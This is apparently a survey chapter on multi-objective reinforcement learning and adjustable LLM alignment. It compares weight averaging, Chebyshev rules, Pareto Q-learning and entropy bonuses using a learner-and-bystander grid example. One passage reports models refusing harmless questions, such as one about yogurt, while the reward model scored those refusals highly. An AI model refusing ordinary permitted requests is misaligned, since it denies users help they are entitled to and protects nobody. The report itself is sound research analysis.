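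On two summarisation tasks, Rame and colleagues compared averaging with training a separate model for each weight. They measured the area between each front and an ideal point, so lower scores were better. Averaging needed only two training runs, and it scored close to separate training on news articles (0.367 against 0.340) and slightly better on Reddit posts (1.176 against 1.186).

The theoretical support for averaging is much weaker than these results. Rame and colleagues proved that averaging is approximately optimal only in a simplified case, where each reward falls quadratically from its peak and all the rewards curve along the same directions. A one-parameter model shows why these conditions matter. Suppose the task reward is −θ² and the bystander's is −(θ − 1)². The best values are 0 for the task and 1 for the bystander, and the best compromise at equal weights is their average, 0.5.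 But if the bystander's reward is −4(θ − 1)², the best compromise is 0.8. An owner who wants equal weights and averages the two copies equally still gets 0.5, which gives the bystander too little. With many parameters, the best compromise may not be any average of the two copies.

Shi, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives*, proved that this can happen under the most common form of training, which penalises a model for moving away from its starting point. They proposed combining the models' probabilities instead. With a penalty of strength β, the best policy for reward $R_i$ is

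$$\pi_i(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{R_i(y)/\beta}$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the starting model and $y$ is an answer. If one raises each policy to the power of its weight and multiplies them, the rewards add up in the exponent:

$$\pi_1(y)^{w_1}\,\pi_2(y)^{w_2} \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{(w_1R_1(y)+w_2R_2(y))/\beta}$$

This is exactly the best policy for the weighted reward if the weights add up to 1 and each model is optimal for its own reward. In practice, Shi and colleagues combine probabilities one token at a time, which approximates that policy. Every model has to run for each token. With equal weights on three objectives, their method improved on parameter averaging by 12.8% overall.

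Multiplying probabilities also gives a cautious model more influence than the mixing that Mujtaba and colleagues used. With equal weights in the guard example, mixing leaves a 37% chance of killing, whereas multiplying leaves 24%. If the classifier's probability for killing fell towards zero, the product would too, but the mixture would never go below 35%.

### Stating the trade-off in the prompt

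Rewards-in-Context needs only one language model. Yang, Pan and colleagues scored existing answers with several reward models and added the scores to the prompts. They trained the language model to imitate each answer given its prompt and scores. Users can later request high scores, and the model writes the kind of answer that received such scores in training.

The method still has to convert the user's weights into target scores. With two objectives, it requests the maximum score for any objective with a weight of at least 0.5. For an objective with a lower weight, it doubles the weight and requests a score that fraction of the way from the lowest to the highest. If a user gives harmlessness a weight of 0.8 and helpfulness 0.2, the method requests the highest harmlessness score and a helpfulness score 40% of the way up its range.

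Training took up to 153 hours of processor time, compared with 623 for rewarded soups and 1,477 for separate models at five weights. The fronts were also better than with either alternative, although the same reward models labelled the training data and scored the results. Yang, Pan and colleagues warned that malicious users could request harmful scores, and recommended additional checks and filters. *One Model for All* (2026) also treats the numbers in the prompt as targets, but uses reinforcement learning to bring the model's scores close to them.

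### Choosing which weights to practise

*Which Preferences to Train On?* (Lee, Cho and Park, 2026) returns to weights instead of target scores. Each prompt begins with an instruction such as "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful", followed by a short description of each objective. A single model learns from a weighted sum of advantages, much like the weight-conditioned policies for robots. The new part is how the algorithm chooses which weights to train on.

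Most earlier methods draw training weights from a distribution that the designer fixes. Lee and colleagues found that the best distribution depends on the objectives. Of three fixed distributions, the one that drew mostly balanced weights worked best for trading harmlessness against helpfulness, but worst for trading humour against helpfulness. A good average can also hide poor performance on some weights. If a model gains one point on 90% of the weights and loses one point on the hardest 10%, its average still rises by 0.8 points.

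They therefore set up a contest in which the model tries to raise its score while an adversary looks for weights at which the score is low:

$$\max_{\theta}\ \min_{\mathbf{c}}\ \mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{w}\sim\text{Dir}(\mathbf{c})}\left[\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{J}(\theta,\mathbf{w})\right]$$

Here θ stands for the model's parameters, and **J** is the vector of average rewards it earns when the prompt contains the weights **w**. The adversary draws weights from a Dirichlet distribution, whose shape depends on the positive numbers in **c**, one per objective. With two objectives, **c** = (1, 1) makes every split of the weight equally likely, (5, 5) favours even splits, and (0.5, 0.5) favours the extremes. Training starts at (1, 1) and repeats these steps:

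1. Draw weights for eight prompts, let the model answer them, and score the answers.
2. Estimate $g_i$, the change in the average score if $c_i$ increased slightly.
3. Multiply each $c_i$ by $e^{-\eta g_i}$, where η controls the step size. This makes weights with low scores more likely.
4. Draw new weights for 64 prompts, and use the model's answers to improve it with PPO.

Lee and colleagues give the adversary a smoothed rank of each reward within the batch instead of the raw reward, so that an objective with numerically larger rewards does not dominate. The model still learns from the raw rewards.

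A model can score low even when it has little left to learn. In Craft World, suppose the weights add up to 1 and the learner already behaves perfectly at every weight. It scores −24 with all the weight on its own task, −25 with all of it on the neighbour, and −29 with equal weights. The adversary would keep choosing balanced weights even though the learner cannot improve there. If the learner still had something to learn near one end of the range, it would get little practice at it. Lee and colleagues call the adversary's scoring a heuristic and rely on experiments to justify it.

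They tested the method on LLaMA-2-7B. The table shows their results for harmlessness against helpfulness on BeaverTails, a set of prompts that mostly invite harmful answers. The average and worst scores are taken over the weighted sums at the 11 weights they tested. Bone Soups refines rewarded soups.

| Method | Processor hours | Hypervolume | Average score | Worst score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial weights | 8.95 | 10.59 | 1.32 | 0.76 |
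| Bone Soups | at least 18.78 | 9.48 | 1.12 | 0.41 |
| Rewarded soups | 18.53 | 8.79 | 0.98 | 0.29 |
| Rewards-in-Context | 20.12 | 6.60 | 0.83 | 0.02 |

Lee and colleagues also trained a separate model for each of the 11 weights, which took 101.94 hours in total, or about 9.3 hours per model. The adjustable model therefore took slightly less time to train than one fixed-weight model. In their plots, its front matches or exceeds that of the separate models, but they do not report hypervolumes for the latter. No model could beat one trained perfectly for a given weight at that weight, so wherever the adjustable model did better, the separate model must not have reached the optimum. This result weakens the argument that an adjustable policy must do worse because it divides its training among many weights, at least for two objectives at this scale.

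The adversarial method's advantage was smaller for summaries, where the two reward models barely conflicted. Its hypervolume was almost the same as Bone Soups', and its worst score was lower. But the method carried over to new objectives. A model trained on harmlessness and helpfulness could trade humour against helpfulness when only the prompt changed, covering a range four to five times as wide as the untrained base model did with the same prompts.

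### A harmless answer and a harmed bystander

These chatbot experiments measure harmlessness with a reward model that scores the text of an answer. The score is related to the welfare of third parties, since instructions for making a bomb endanger people outside the conversation. But it doesn't measure what happens to those people, and an answer that protects nobody can still get a high score.

Lee and colleagues found that when most of the weight was on harmlessness, models trained on one dataset refused to answer harmless questions, including one about the health benefits of yogurt. The reward model used in training gave these refusals high scores, while another harmlessness model penalised them. The refusals were less helpful to users and made no bystander safer, although the training scores looked like a normal trade-off between two objectives.

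The difference matters more once a language model can act. An assistant that books the last hospital appointment for its user may write a polite message while a patient in greater need goes without one. A score for the message would miss that harm. To include it in the trade-off, the developer would need a reward for how the other patient fares, as Alamdari and colleagues had for the second agent in Craft World. MACHIAVELLI comes closer to this than the chatbot tests because its labels describe what an action does to other characters, although those characters are fictional.

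*Steerable Multi-Objective Group-Relative Preference Optimization with Jointly Trained Low-Rank Adapters* (2026) includes a task in which a model rewrites online comments and must keep the original wording while removing clues to the writer's age or occupation. One reward measures how much of the wording is kept, and the other depends on whether a second language model still finds evidence of those details. If the person requesting the rewrite is not the writer, the second reward protects a third party. The comments are synthetic, so the experiment involves no real person's privacy.

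Vamplew and colleagues define stakeholders to include people affected by a system's decisions as well as its users, and argue that the rewards must cover everything any stakeholder considers relevant. If an agent's training scored only its answers to the user, a prompt asking it to be "80% useful to me, 20% considerate of others" would change how considerate it sounds, but might do nothing for the people its actions affect.

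## The case for covering the parts of the front that no weight selects

An owner can set a caring coefficient, move a slider or type "80% harmless" into a prompt. If the agent then maximises a weighted sum, there are some policies on the Pareto front that no setting selects, and one of them may be the compromise the owner wanted.

### A compromise that never comes first

In Craft World, the learner can keep the key (A), return it on the way out (B) or let its neighbour go first (C). Consider a hypothetical fourth policy, D, with a return pair of (−30, −30). The original experiment produced nothing like it. Under D, the learner might make its box first and then carry the key part of the way back to its neighbour. Compared with B, the learner loses 5 points and the neighbour gains 3. Compared with C, the learner gains 3 and the neighbour loses 5.

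None of the other policies dominates D, because A and B are worse for the neighbour and C is worse for the learner. D is therefore on the Pareto front, provided that the learner may not toss a coin between B and C, which would average (−29, −29). But D needs a high coefficient α to beat B and a low one to beat C:

$$-30 - 30\alpha > -25 - 33\alpha \quad\text{only if}\quad \alpha > 5/3$$

$$-30 - 30\alpha > -33 - 25\alpha \quad\text{only if}\quad \alpha < 3/5$$

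No coefficient is both above 5/3 and below 3/5, so none selects D. D comes closest at a coefficient of 1, where it scores −60, two points behind B and C.

Plotting the task return against the neighbour's return shows why. All return pairs with the same weighted score lie on a straight line whose slope depends on the weight. Maximising the score means sliding this line outwards until it touches only the last policy or policies it can reach. At a coefficient of 1, it stops at B and C, with D slightly inside. Changing the weight tilts the line, but it then pivots on B or C and never enters the dent between them. Return pairs in such dents form the concave part of the front.

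If an owner starts with B and gradually raises the coefficient to find a compromise, the selected policy will switch directly to C. Optimistic Linear Support would not help, because A, B and C already include an optimal policy for every linear weight.

Some policies in a dent of the front are not worth having. If D did not exist, a policy at (−32, −32) would be on the front too, even though its total is six points worse than that of B or C. But there can be good reasons to want D. If each agent has to finish within 30 steps, B makes the neighbour late, C makes the learner late, and only D gets both out on time.

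### Requirements that act as limits

In *Human-aligned artificial intelligence is a multiobjective problem* (2018), Vamplew, Dazeley and colleagues examined ethical, legal and safety frameworks proposed for constraining AI. All these frameworks require a decision-maker to consider several factors that can conflict. Vamplew and colleagues showed that utility functions can represent the frameworks, but argued that the usual approach of maximising the expected value of a single number supports such decisions poorly. They proposed keeping the factors in a vector and choosing actions with a non-linear rule.

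A weighted sum lets a large enough gain in one objective make up for a loss in another, which is a problem if a requirement is meant to be a limit. Being more productive doesn't entitle a factory to break a noise limit, but under any fixed weight on noise, enough extra output will outweigh the breach. Ethical embedding addresses this with a large weight, but that can overshoot when the requirement is only to reach a certain level. With D available, any coefficient high enough to get the neighbour out within 30 steps produces C, which makes the learner take three more steps than necessary.

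A thresholded lexicographic rule avoids this. The designer sets a level $T$ that is good enough for the neighbour, and the agent first maximises

$$\min(V_{\text{bystander}},\, T)$$

It then uses the task return to choose among the policies that tie. Different levels produce different choices:

| Level $T$ for the neighbour | Policies that reach it | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| −123 | A, B, C, D | A |
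| −33 | B, C, D | B |
| −30 | C, D | D |
| −25 | C | C |

With two objectives, the designer can use this rule to reach any point on the front, including those in dents, by setting $T$ to that point's bystander return. No other policy that reaches the same level can do better on the task, because it would then dominate the point, and no point on the front is dominated. The designer still has to choose a number, but "within 30 steps" is probably easier to discuss than an exchange rate between two agents' time.

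### Agents that put things back

Vamplew, Foale and colleagues (2021), in *Potential-based multiobjective reinforcement learning approaches to low-impact agents for AI safety*, tested several lexicographic rules on agents that had to do a task while disturbing little else. They derived the second reward directly from the state of the environment, so nobody had to list the things that mattered. Suppose Φ(s) is zero when everything is as the agent found it, and falls as the environment changes. The impact reward for moving from state $s$ to state $s'$ is the change in Φ:

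$$r_{\text{impact}} = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Without discounting, these rewards add up to the difference between the last state and the first. The agent loses a point for opening a door and regains it for closing the door again, so it has a reason to undo the changes it makes.

The test environments were small grids. In one, the agent carried bottles along a corridor and sometimes dropped them. In another, it had to move a box out of its way, and the quickest push left the box stuck in a corner. In a third, it could go through doors and leave them open (6 moves), go through and close them (8 moves), or take a longer corridor (10 moves). The researchers judged each agent by a score hidden from it, which included penalties for the damage. They compared the low-impact agents with an ordinary Q-learning agent that had only the task reward.

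The thresholded agents could find policies that balanced the task against its side effects. But during training, some stopped doing anything useful in situations where the risk of breaking the limit was too high, since an agent that strictly puts safety first has little reason to carry a bottle it might drop.

These experiments are better evidence for having a second objective than for using a non-linear rule. In the door environment, closing the doors takes two extra moves. If leaving them open counts as one unit of impact, any linear weight above 2 also makes the agent close them. The non-linear rule's advantage there is that the designer doesn't have to find such a weight.

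Vamplew and colleagues also found that non-linear rules work poorly with noisy value estimates. In Craft World, suppose the required level for the neighbour is −30 and the learner estimates D's return for the neighbour as −30.1. D appears to miss the level, so the learner switches to C and loses three points on its own task. In a weighted sum, the same error would change D's score by only 0.1 times the coefficient.

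Vamplew, Watkins and colleagues (2024), in *Issues with Value-Based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, identify two problems with learning action values under such rules: sensitivity to overestimates and what they call value function interference. Craft World can illustrate the second. Suppose the learner scores each policy by the result of whichever agent does worse, so B and C both score −33 and D scores −30. If the learner breaks the tie between B and C at random during training, its stored estimate drifts towards their average, (−29, −29). That estimate scores −29, which is better than D's −30, so the learner follows B or C instead of D, and one of the two agents gets −33.

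### Storing sets of return vectors

Another approach is to apply no utility function during training and to discard only what is dominated. Pareto Q-learning, which Kristof Van Moffaert and Ann Nowé introduced in 2014, stores a set of return vectors for each action in each state. For an environment without chance, the update is roughly

$$\mathcal{Q}(s,a) = \mathbf{r}(s,a) + \gamma\,\text{ND}\left(\bigcup_{a'} \mathcal{Q}(s',a')\right)$$

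The learner collects all the vectors it has stored for the next state, and ND removes any that another vector dominates. The learner then discounts the rest and adds the immediate reward to each.

Suppose that taking the key first can lead to A, B or D, and that waiting leads to C. At the start of the episode, the learner has three vectors for taking the key and one for waiting. None of the four dominates another, so the learner keeps them all. It keeps D because it doesn't select policies by their weighted sums. If there were also a policy at (−31, −31), the learner would delete it, since D is better for both agents.

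After training, the owner picks a vector from the set for the starting state. To follow it, the learner subtracts each reward as it arrives and chooses an action whose set contains the remainder. This takes a lot of memory, because every action in every state needs its own set. Random outcomes make the problem worse, because if an action can lead to either of two states with four vectors each, the learner has 16 combinations to consider.

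### Requesting a return

*Pareto Conditioned Networks* (Reymond, Bargiacchi and Nowé, 2022) replaces the table of sets with one neural network. Instead of a weight, its owner enters a desired return pair and the number of steps in which to reach it. The network learns from its own past episodes. If an action led to a total of (−30, −30) over the next 30 steps, the network learns to predict that action when given the same state, return and number of steps. Training is therefore a classification problem, which avoids the shifting targets that make Q-learning unstable.

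The procedure is as follows:

1. The agent acts at random for a few episodes, and the algorithm stores them.
2. It turns every step into an example, with the state, the remaining return and the remaining steps as the input and the action as the label.
3. The network trains on these examples.
4. The algorithm picks a stored return that no other dominates and raises one of its objectives slightly. In Craft World, it might turn B's (−25, −33) into a request for (−25, −31).
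5. The agent tries to meet the request, and the algorithm stores the resulting episode, whether or not the agent succeeded.

Steps 2 to 5 then repeat. The store has a limited size, so the algorithm preferentially deletes episodes whose returns are dominated or very similar to those of other episodes. This keeps examples from one part of the front from displacing the rest. During an episode, the agent updates its request after each step. If each agent loses a point in one step, a request for (−30, −30) in 30 steps becomes (−29, −29) in 29.

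Reymond and colleagues tested the network on Deep Sea Treasure, a standard problem in which a submarine can collect one of ten treasures. The more valuable treasures are further away, so they take more fuel to reach. The ten best return pairs form a concave front. Their network was the only one of three methods to recover all ten pairs. Another method, which trained separate policies with weighted updates, found only the two extremes, the nearest treasure and the most valuable one.

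The rival's hypervolume was nevertheless 98% of the network's. In Craft World, adding D to A, B and C would raise the hypervolume by 0.6%, from 1,518 to 1,527. Hypervolume mostly depends on the policies at the outer corners of the front, so an owner can't rely on it to reveal a missing compromise. Reymond and colleagues also measured the largest gap between the true front and the nearest policy found, which was 0.04 for their network and 0.67 for the rival.

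Another of their tests is closer to a conflict between people. An agent controls the traffic lights where a two-lane road crosses a single-lane one, and its objectives are to let more cars through and to shorten their waits. The network's policies dominated those of the other two methods almost everywhere. The exception was the policy of never changing the lights, which all three methods found. Under that policy, only cars on the main road get through, and drivers on the minor road wait indefinitely.

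The network produces deterministic policies. Reymond and colleagues give the example of a hydroelectric dam, whose operator would not want a policy with some probability of draining the reservoir, even if it were optimal on average. In its 2022 form, the method only works when the agent chooses from a list of actions, so it can't control most robot joints.

The owner also has to request something possible. Nothing in Craft World achieves (−24, −25), and training gives the network no example of how to respond to that request. Chance causes a similar problem, because if a stored episode went well by luck, requesting its return again won't make the same luck recur.

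### Minimising the largest shortfall

Chebyshev scalarization, which some papers spell Tchebycheff, keeps the weights but replaces the sum. The designer first chooses an ideal point **z**, which has the best return for each objective separately. The score of a policy is its largest weighted shortfall from that point, and the lowest score wins:

$$\max\left(w_{\text{task}}\,(z_{\text{task}} - V_{\text{task}}),\ \ w_{\text{bystander}}\,(z_{\text{bystander}} - V_{\text{bystander}})\right)$$

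The best task return in Craft World is −24 and the best return for the neighbour is −25, so the ideal point is (−24, −25). With equal weights, one can simply compare the shortfalls:

| Policy | Task shortfall | Neighbour's shortfall | Larger of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 98 | 98 |
| B | 1 | 8 | 8 |
| C | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| D | 6 | 5 | **6** |

D wins because each of the other three leaves one agent further from its best possible result. If the two weights add up to 1, D is the best policy when the neighbour's weight is between 3/7 and 9/14 (about 43% and 64%). B is best between 1/99 and 3/7, C above 9/14, and A below 1/99, so changing the weight can select any of the four policies.

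These weights aren't exchange rates, and their meaning depends on the ideal point. Suppose the designer sets the neighbour's ideal to 0 because the neighbour would ideally spend no time. The larger shortfalls become 123, 33, 25 and 30, so C wins at equal weights. A designer could favour one party by changing the ideal point, and someone who looked only at the weights would not notice.

The rule can also fail to reject a dominated policy. A policy at (−30, −31) would have a shortfall of 6 on each objective, so its score would tie with D's, even though D is just as good for the learner and better for the neighbour.

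### Three methods on two grids

Shah and Jeewa (2025), in *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL*, compared a linear learner, a Chebyshev learner and Pareto Q-learning. The first two used the same Q-learning algorithm, so only the formula for choosing actions differed. The first environment was the concave version of Deep Sea Treasure. Shah and Jeewa trained the linear and Chebyshev learners separately at 11 weights, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, for 400,000 steps each. Pareto Q-learning needs no weights. The results are averages over ten trials:

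| | Linear | Chebyshev | Pareto Q-learning | True front |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solutions | 2 | 3 | 9 | 10 |
| Hypervolume | 777.66 | 779.28 | 801.82 | 801.84 |
| Distance from the true front | 4.12 | 3.61 | 0.14 | 0 |

Across all 11 weights, the linear learner found only the two extremes of the front, as expected from the geometry. It still achieved 97% of the true hypervolume. Pareto Q-learning settled after about 60,000 steps, while the other two kept changing until about 150,000.

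The Chebyshev learner did much worse than the Craft World example would suggest. It usually found one solution between the extremes, and that solution varied from run to run. Eleven weights can't produce more than 11 policies, and several may produce the same one, but that explains only part of the result. Shah and Jeewa saw both scalarized learners find solutions during training and then lose them. They suspect that the formulas are biased toward certain regions of the front.

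The way the learner chooses actions probably contributes as well. At every step, it applies the Chebyshev formula to the return still to come and ignores the rewards already received. Those rewards can affect which action is best when the aim is to minimise the largest shortfall, though not with a weighted sum, where they add the same amount to every option. For example, a learner that has used 28 of its 30 steps should help its neighbour less than one that has used 15, even if both are in the same square. The Craft World calculation avoided this problem because it compared complete episodes.

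The second environment, Four-Room, has many more states. The agent collects three kinds of shapes on its way to a goal, and each kind is a separate objective. Shah and Jeewa trained the scalarized learners at 64 combinations of weights for 800,000 steps each. This time the linear learner did better, finding 12 solutions with a hypervolume of 71.38, while the Chebyshev learner found 9 with a hypervolume of 49. Most combinations of weights either repeated a solution or produced nothing useful. Pareto Q-learning has no result because it could not handle the number of states.

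Nobody knows the true front of Four-Room, but the linear learner's success suggests that much of it is not in a dent. A designer who switches to a Chebyshev rule as a precaution could therefore lose policies that a weighted sum would find. The comparison clearly supports Pareto Q-learning only for problems small enough to fit in a table.

### A smoother rule

A smooth version of the Chebyshev rule deals with ties between a policy and one that it dominates. Kubo and colleagues use

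$$u(\mathbf{V}) = -\tau \log \sum_{i} \exp\left(\frac{w_i\,(z_i - V_i)}{\tau}\right)$$

where τ > 0 controls the smoothing and the highest score wins. The largest shortfall still matters most, but the others count a little. With equal weights and τ = 1, D scores −3.47 and the dominated policy at (−30, −31) scores −3.69, so the tie disappears. B scores −4.03 and C −4.51. As τ approaches zero, the formula approaches the ordinary Chebyshev rule.

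Kubo and colleagues prove three things about this rule in environments with finitely many states and actions:

- For each set of positive weights, exactly one return vector is best, and it is on the Pareto front.
- Every vector on the front is best for some set of weights.
- If no weight falls below a fixed minimum, a small change in the weights changes the best return by at most a proportional amount.

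The proofs allow randomised policies and measure policies by their average returns, so the front they describe has no dents where D could lie. They fix a different weakness of linear weights, which appears along the front's straight edges. If the Craft World learner may choose between B and C at random, every mixture of the two ties at a coefficient of 1, so the weight doesn't determine which mixture the owner gets.

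Under the smooth rule with τ = 1, equal weights select one mixture, in which the learner waits with probability 44% and the average return pair is (−28.5, −29.5). Raising the neighbour's weight from 0.5 to 0.6 raises that probability to 60%, so an owner can adjust the balance gradually. If the learner has to be deterministic, no formula allows gradual adjustment, because there are only a few policies and the choice has to jump from one to another.

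The algorithm finds the best policy by solving a series of weighted-sum problems. In each round, it calculates how much a small improvement in each objective would raise the smooth score, and uses those amounts as temporary weights. A learner that currently follows C is 9 points short on its task and has no shortfall for its neighbour, so the task gets about 90 times as much weight. The algorithm then improves the policy for those weights, with a penalty for moving far from the previous policy, and recalculates the weights. The weights even out as the shortfalls do. After $k$ rounds, the remaining error is at most proportional to $1/k$.

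Kubo and colleagues also built a weight-conditioned version with neural networks. On eight standard tasks, it had the best average rank for hypervolume among recent methods. The proofs do not cover neural networks, and the algorithm has to estimate the ideal point from data.

### Fronts with gaps

Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *GraphAllocBench*, tested how well such methods work when the front has gaps as well as dents. In their simulated city, an agent allocates limited resources to demands such as a food bank. Each objective can be almost any function of what the city produces, so the designer of a problem can build fronts with awkward shapes. Jiang and colleagues trained a PPO agent with the smooth Chebyshev rule, after finding that rule more robust than others on highly non-convex fronts.

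They compared it with PD-MORL, the envelope method and Pareto Set Learning, another method that covers many weights with one model. Each method had five runs of up to a million steps per problem. The table gives the average hypervolume as a share of the best possible for four of the 16 problems on which all the methods competed:

| Problem | PD-MORL | Envelope | Pareto Set Learning | PPO with smooth Chebyshev |
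|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0: smooth, no dents | 0.973 | 0.889 | 0.990 | 1.000 |
| 1c: dents and gaps | 0.136 | 0.065 | 0.211 | 0.282 |
| 2b: several separate segments | 0.676 | 0.548 | 0.912 | 0.599 |
| 3b: dents and gaps, five objectives | 0.013 | 0.112 | 0.197 | 0.295 |

The smooth Chebyshev agent was perfect on the simplest problem. It also had the highest average on the two hardest problems, but it reached less than a third of the possible hypervolume on them. In Deep Sea Treasure, a learner could miss eight of ten solutions and still score 97%, so scores below 30% mean that the agents missed much more than a few compromises.

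Jiang and colleagues trace part of the failure to objectives that give no reward until production passes a certain level. If the level is 5 units, the agent should make either more than 5 or none. An agent whose behaviour changes gradually with the weights may instead make 3, which uses up resources for no reward. On problem 1c, only 54% of the smooth Chebyshev agent's solutions were undominated by its other solutions. Many of the rest got no reward on one objective and less than the best possible reward on the other.

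A method can still do well on an awkward front. On problem 2b, Pareto Set Learning reached 91% of the possible hypervolume, while the smooth Chebyshev agent got stuck on solutions that were only locally good. No method did well on 1c or 3b, but both problems combine dents and gaps with rewards that are hard to find, so we can't tell from the scores how much each feature contributes. The results also varied widely between runs. On 1c, the best average was 0.282 with a standard deviation of 0.213, too much variation to rank the methods with confidence after five runs.

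## Whether averaging over runs makes the missing parts unimportant

No weight selects policy D, the compromise at (−30, −30), but D is on the Pareto front only if the learner may not randomise. A fair coin toss between returning the key (B) and letting the neighbour go first (C) averages (−29, −29), which is better for both agents. A defender of linear weights can therefore argue that the compromises they miss were never worth having.

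Lu, Herman and Yu (2023) proved a general version of this reply in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning: Convexity, Stationarity and Pareto Optimality*. Their theorem covers stationary policies, which choose actions from the current state alone, possibly at random. In an environment with finitely many states and actions, the expected discounted returns of these policies form a convex set, meaning that every point on the straight line between two achievable return pairs is also achievable. Every Pareto-optimal expected return therefore maximizes the weighted sum of the objectives for some linear weight. Researchers had assumed for more than a decade that these sets were irregular, and Lu and colleagues call this assumption the key reason for the belief that linear weights are too weak.

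### How randomising fills the dents

The shorter of their two proofs uses occupancy measures. The occupancy of a state and action is the share of the agent's discounted time that it spends in that state taking that action:

$$x(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,\Pr(s_t = s,\ a_t = a)$$

The shares add up to 1. To get the policy's return pair, one multiplies each share by the reward pair for that state and action and adds up the results:

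$$\mathbf{V}^{\pi} = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_{s,a} x(s,a)\,\mathbf{r}(s,a)$$

Averaging the occupancies of two policies therefore averages their return pairs. It remains to show that some policy has the averaged occupancy. A table of shares is a genuine occupancy if the time spent in each state matches the rate at which the agent arrives there:

$$\sum_a x(s',a) = (1-\gamma)\,\mu(s') + \gamma\sum_{s,a} \Pr(s' \mid s,a)\,x(s,a)$$

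where μ gives the probabilities of the starting states. These equations are linear, so if two tables satisfy them, their average does too. One can then read off a policy by dividing each action's share by the total for its state:

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{x(s,a)}{\sum_{a'} x(s,a')}$$

This policy randomises in each state where the original two differ. If one of them visits a state nine times as often as the other, an equal mixture mostly follows that policy there.

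A small example from Lu and colleagues shows what happens to a dent. The environment has two states, and after each step the next state is equally likely to be either, whatever the agent does. In the first state the agent can take a reward of (5, 1) or (1, 5), and in the second it can take (10, 1) or (5, 2). With a discount factor of 0.5 and a start in the first state, the four deterministic policies have these returns:

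| Reward taken in the first state | Reward taken in the second state | Return pair |
|---|---|---|
| (5, 1) | (10, 1) | (12.5, 2) |
| (5, 1) | (5, 2) | (10, 2.5) |
| (1, 5) | (10, 1) | (6.5, 8) |
| (1, 5) | (5, 2) | (4, 8.5) |

None of the four dominates another, but no weight selects (10, 2.5), just as no weight selects D. If the agent always takes (10, 1) in the second state and takes (1, 5) in the first state with probability 5/12, its expected return is (10, 4.5). This dominates (10, 2.5), so the policy that returns (10, 2.5) is no longer Pareto-optimal, and nobody who cares only about averages has a reason to want it.

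Parts of this were already known. Lu and colleagues cite a 1995 result for policies with memory and a 2009 result for agents that pick one deterministic policy at the start of each episode. They prove that an agent can do equally well by randomising its action in each state, without remembering its past. Li and colleagues also note that adding memory produces no new expected returns.

For systems judged by their average cost per step, Luo and Pappas prove that the owner never needs to mix more deterministic policies than there are objectives, even if the utility function is non-linear, as long as it always rewards an improvement. With one task and one bystander, the owner can keep the deterministic policies at the vertices of the front and mix at most two of them. Roijers and colleagues likewise observed that when randomising is acceptable, one can build the rest of the front from a convex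 coverage set. The owner would then not need Pareto Q-learning and its large tables of return vectors, which would save considerable storage.

However, Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) stress in *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* that the theorem does not hold in general for deterministic policies. If a hospital refuses to choose medicines at random, its Pareto front still has the dents.

### Why algorithms miss points that a weight can select

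Lu and colleagues give two reasons why a sweep over weights usually misses some points on the front, even when each point has a weight that selects it.

Most reinforcement learning algorithms tend to produce deterministic policies, which is harmless when there is only one reward. With several rewards, almost every point on the Pareto front requires a randomised policy, so an algorithm that produces only deterministic policies can reach only the front's vertices.

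The other reason is that randomised policies are optimal only at isolated weights. In the two-state example, with weights that add up to 1, this happens only when the first objective's weight is exactly one half or exactly one sixth. Above one half the best return is (12.5, 2), between one sixth and one half it is (6.5, 8), and below one sixth it is (4, 8.5). These are all vertices, so even a weight of 0.5001 gives a vertex. At exactly one half, all the policies along the edge between (12.5, 2) and (6.5, 8) tie, like the mixtures of B and C in Craft World.

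A network that takes the weight as an input has to learn these jumps. When Lu and colleagues trained one on the example, its estimates fluctuated around the vertices and moved gradually between two of them, where the true answer jumps.

### A bonus for randomness

Their remedy is to pay the agent for randomising. At each step, every objective receives the same bonus:

$$\tilde{\mathbf{r}} = \mathbf{r}(s,a) + \beta\, H(\pi(\cdot \mid s))\,(1,1), \qquad H(\pi) = -\sum_a \pi(a)\log\pi(a)$$

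β sets the strength of the bonus, and H is the entropy of the agent's choice, which is 0 when the action is certain and about 0.69 for a fair coin toss between two actions. Entropy is strongly concave, so the first bit of randomness increases the bonus much more than the last. This turns the straight edges of the front into curves. Lu and colleagues prove that each positive weight then selects exactly one return pair, that a small change in the weight changes this pair only slightly, and that the weights together reach the whole front of the problem with the bonus included.

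In the two-state example with β = 0.5, the agent takes (1, 5) in the first state half the time when the weights are equal. Raising the second objective's weight from 0.5 to 0.55 increases that share to 69%, compared with 100% without the bonus.

The resulting algorithm, CAPQL (concave-augmented Pareto Q-learning), got higher average weighted returns than the envelope method and an older related method on four simulated robots, and its results varied less between runs. The test weights were all fairly balanced, so the comparison leaves out the extremes. On the robot with two objectives, for example, neither weight could fall below about 29%. The strength of the bonus also needs tuning. On a hopping robot, a strength of 0.8 gave stable training but worse final performance than 0.2.

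When an agent's choices affect a bystander, averages hide a drawback of the entropy bonus. Suppose the Craft World learner chooses once, at the start, between keeping the key (A), returning it (B) and waiting (C), and gets the bonus only for that choice. With β = 2 and equal weights, it returns the key half the time, waits half the time, and almost never keeps the key. If the neighbour instead gets 5% of the weight, which is more than four times the share at which returning the key becomes the better choice, the learner returns the key in 84% of episodes, waits in 2%, and leaves with the key in 14%, stranding its neighbour. Halving the bonus reduces that 14% to about 3%. The learner gives up some weighted return in exchange for entropy, and sometimes the neighbour bears nearly all of the loss.

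### The outcome that never happens

Choosing between B and C with a fair coin has a related problem. The average is (−29, −29), but no single episode produces that result. The neighbour gets −33 half the time and −25 the other half.

Suppose the neighbour has to catch a bus and must never fall below −31. Under the coin toss, it misses the bus in half of all episodes. It always catches the bus under C or D, but C takes the learner three more steps. A designer who discarded D because the coin toss dominates it would have lost the best policy for this requirement.

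Whether D matters thus depends on when the designer applies the utility function. Writing **G** for the return pair of a single episode, the two possibilities are

$$\text{SER: } u(\mathbb{E}[\mathbf{G}]) \qquad\qquad \text{ESR: } \mathbb{E}[u(\mathbf{G})]$$

Scalarized expected return (SER) is the score of the average return pair over many episodes, while expected scalarized return (ESR) is the average of the scores of the individual episodes. The two are equal when the score is a weighted sum, because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages, but they generally differ for other utility functions.

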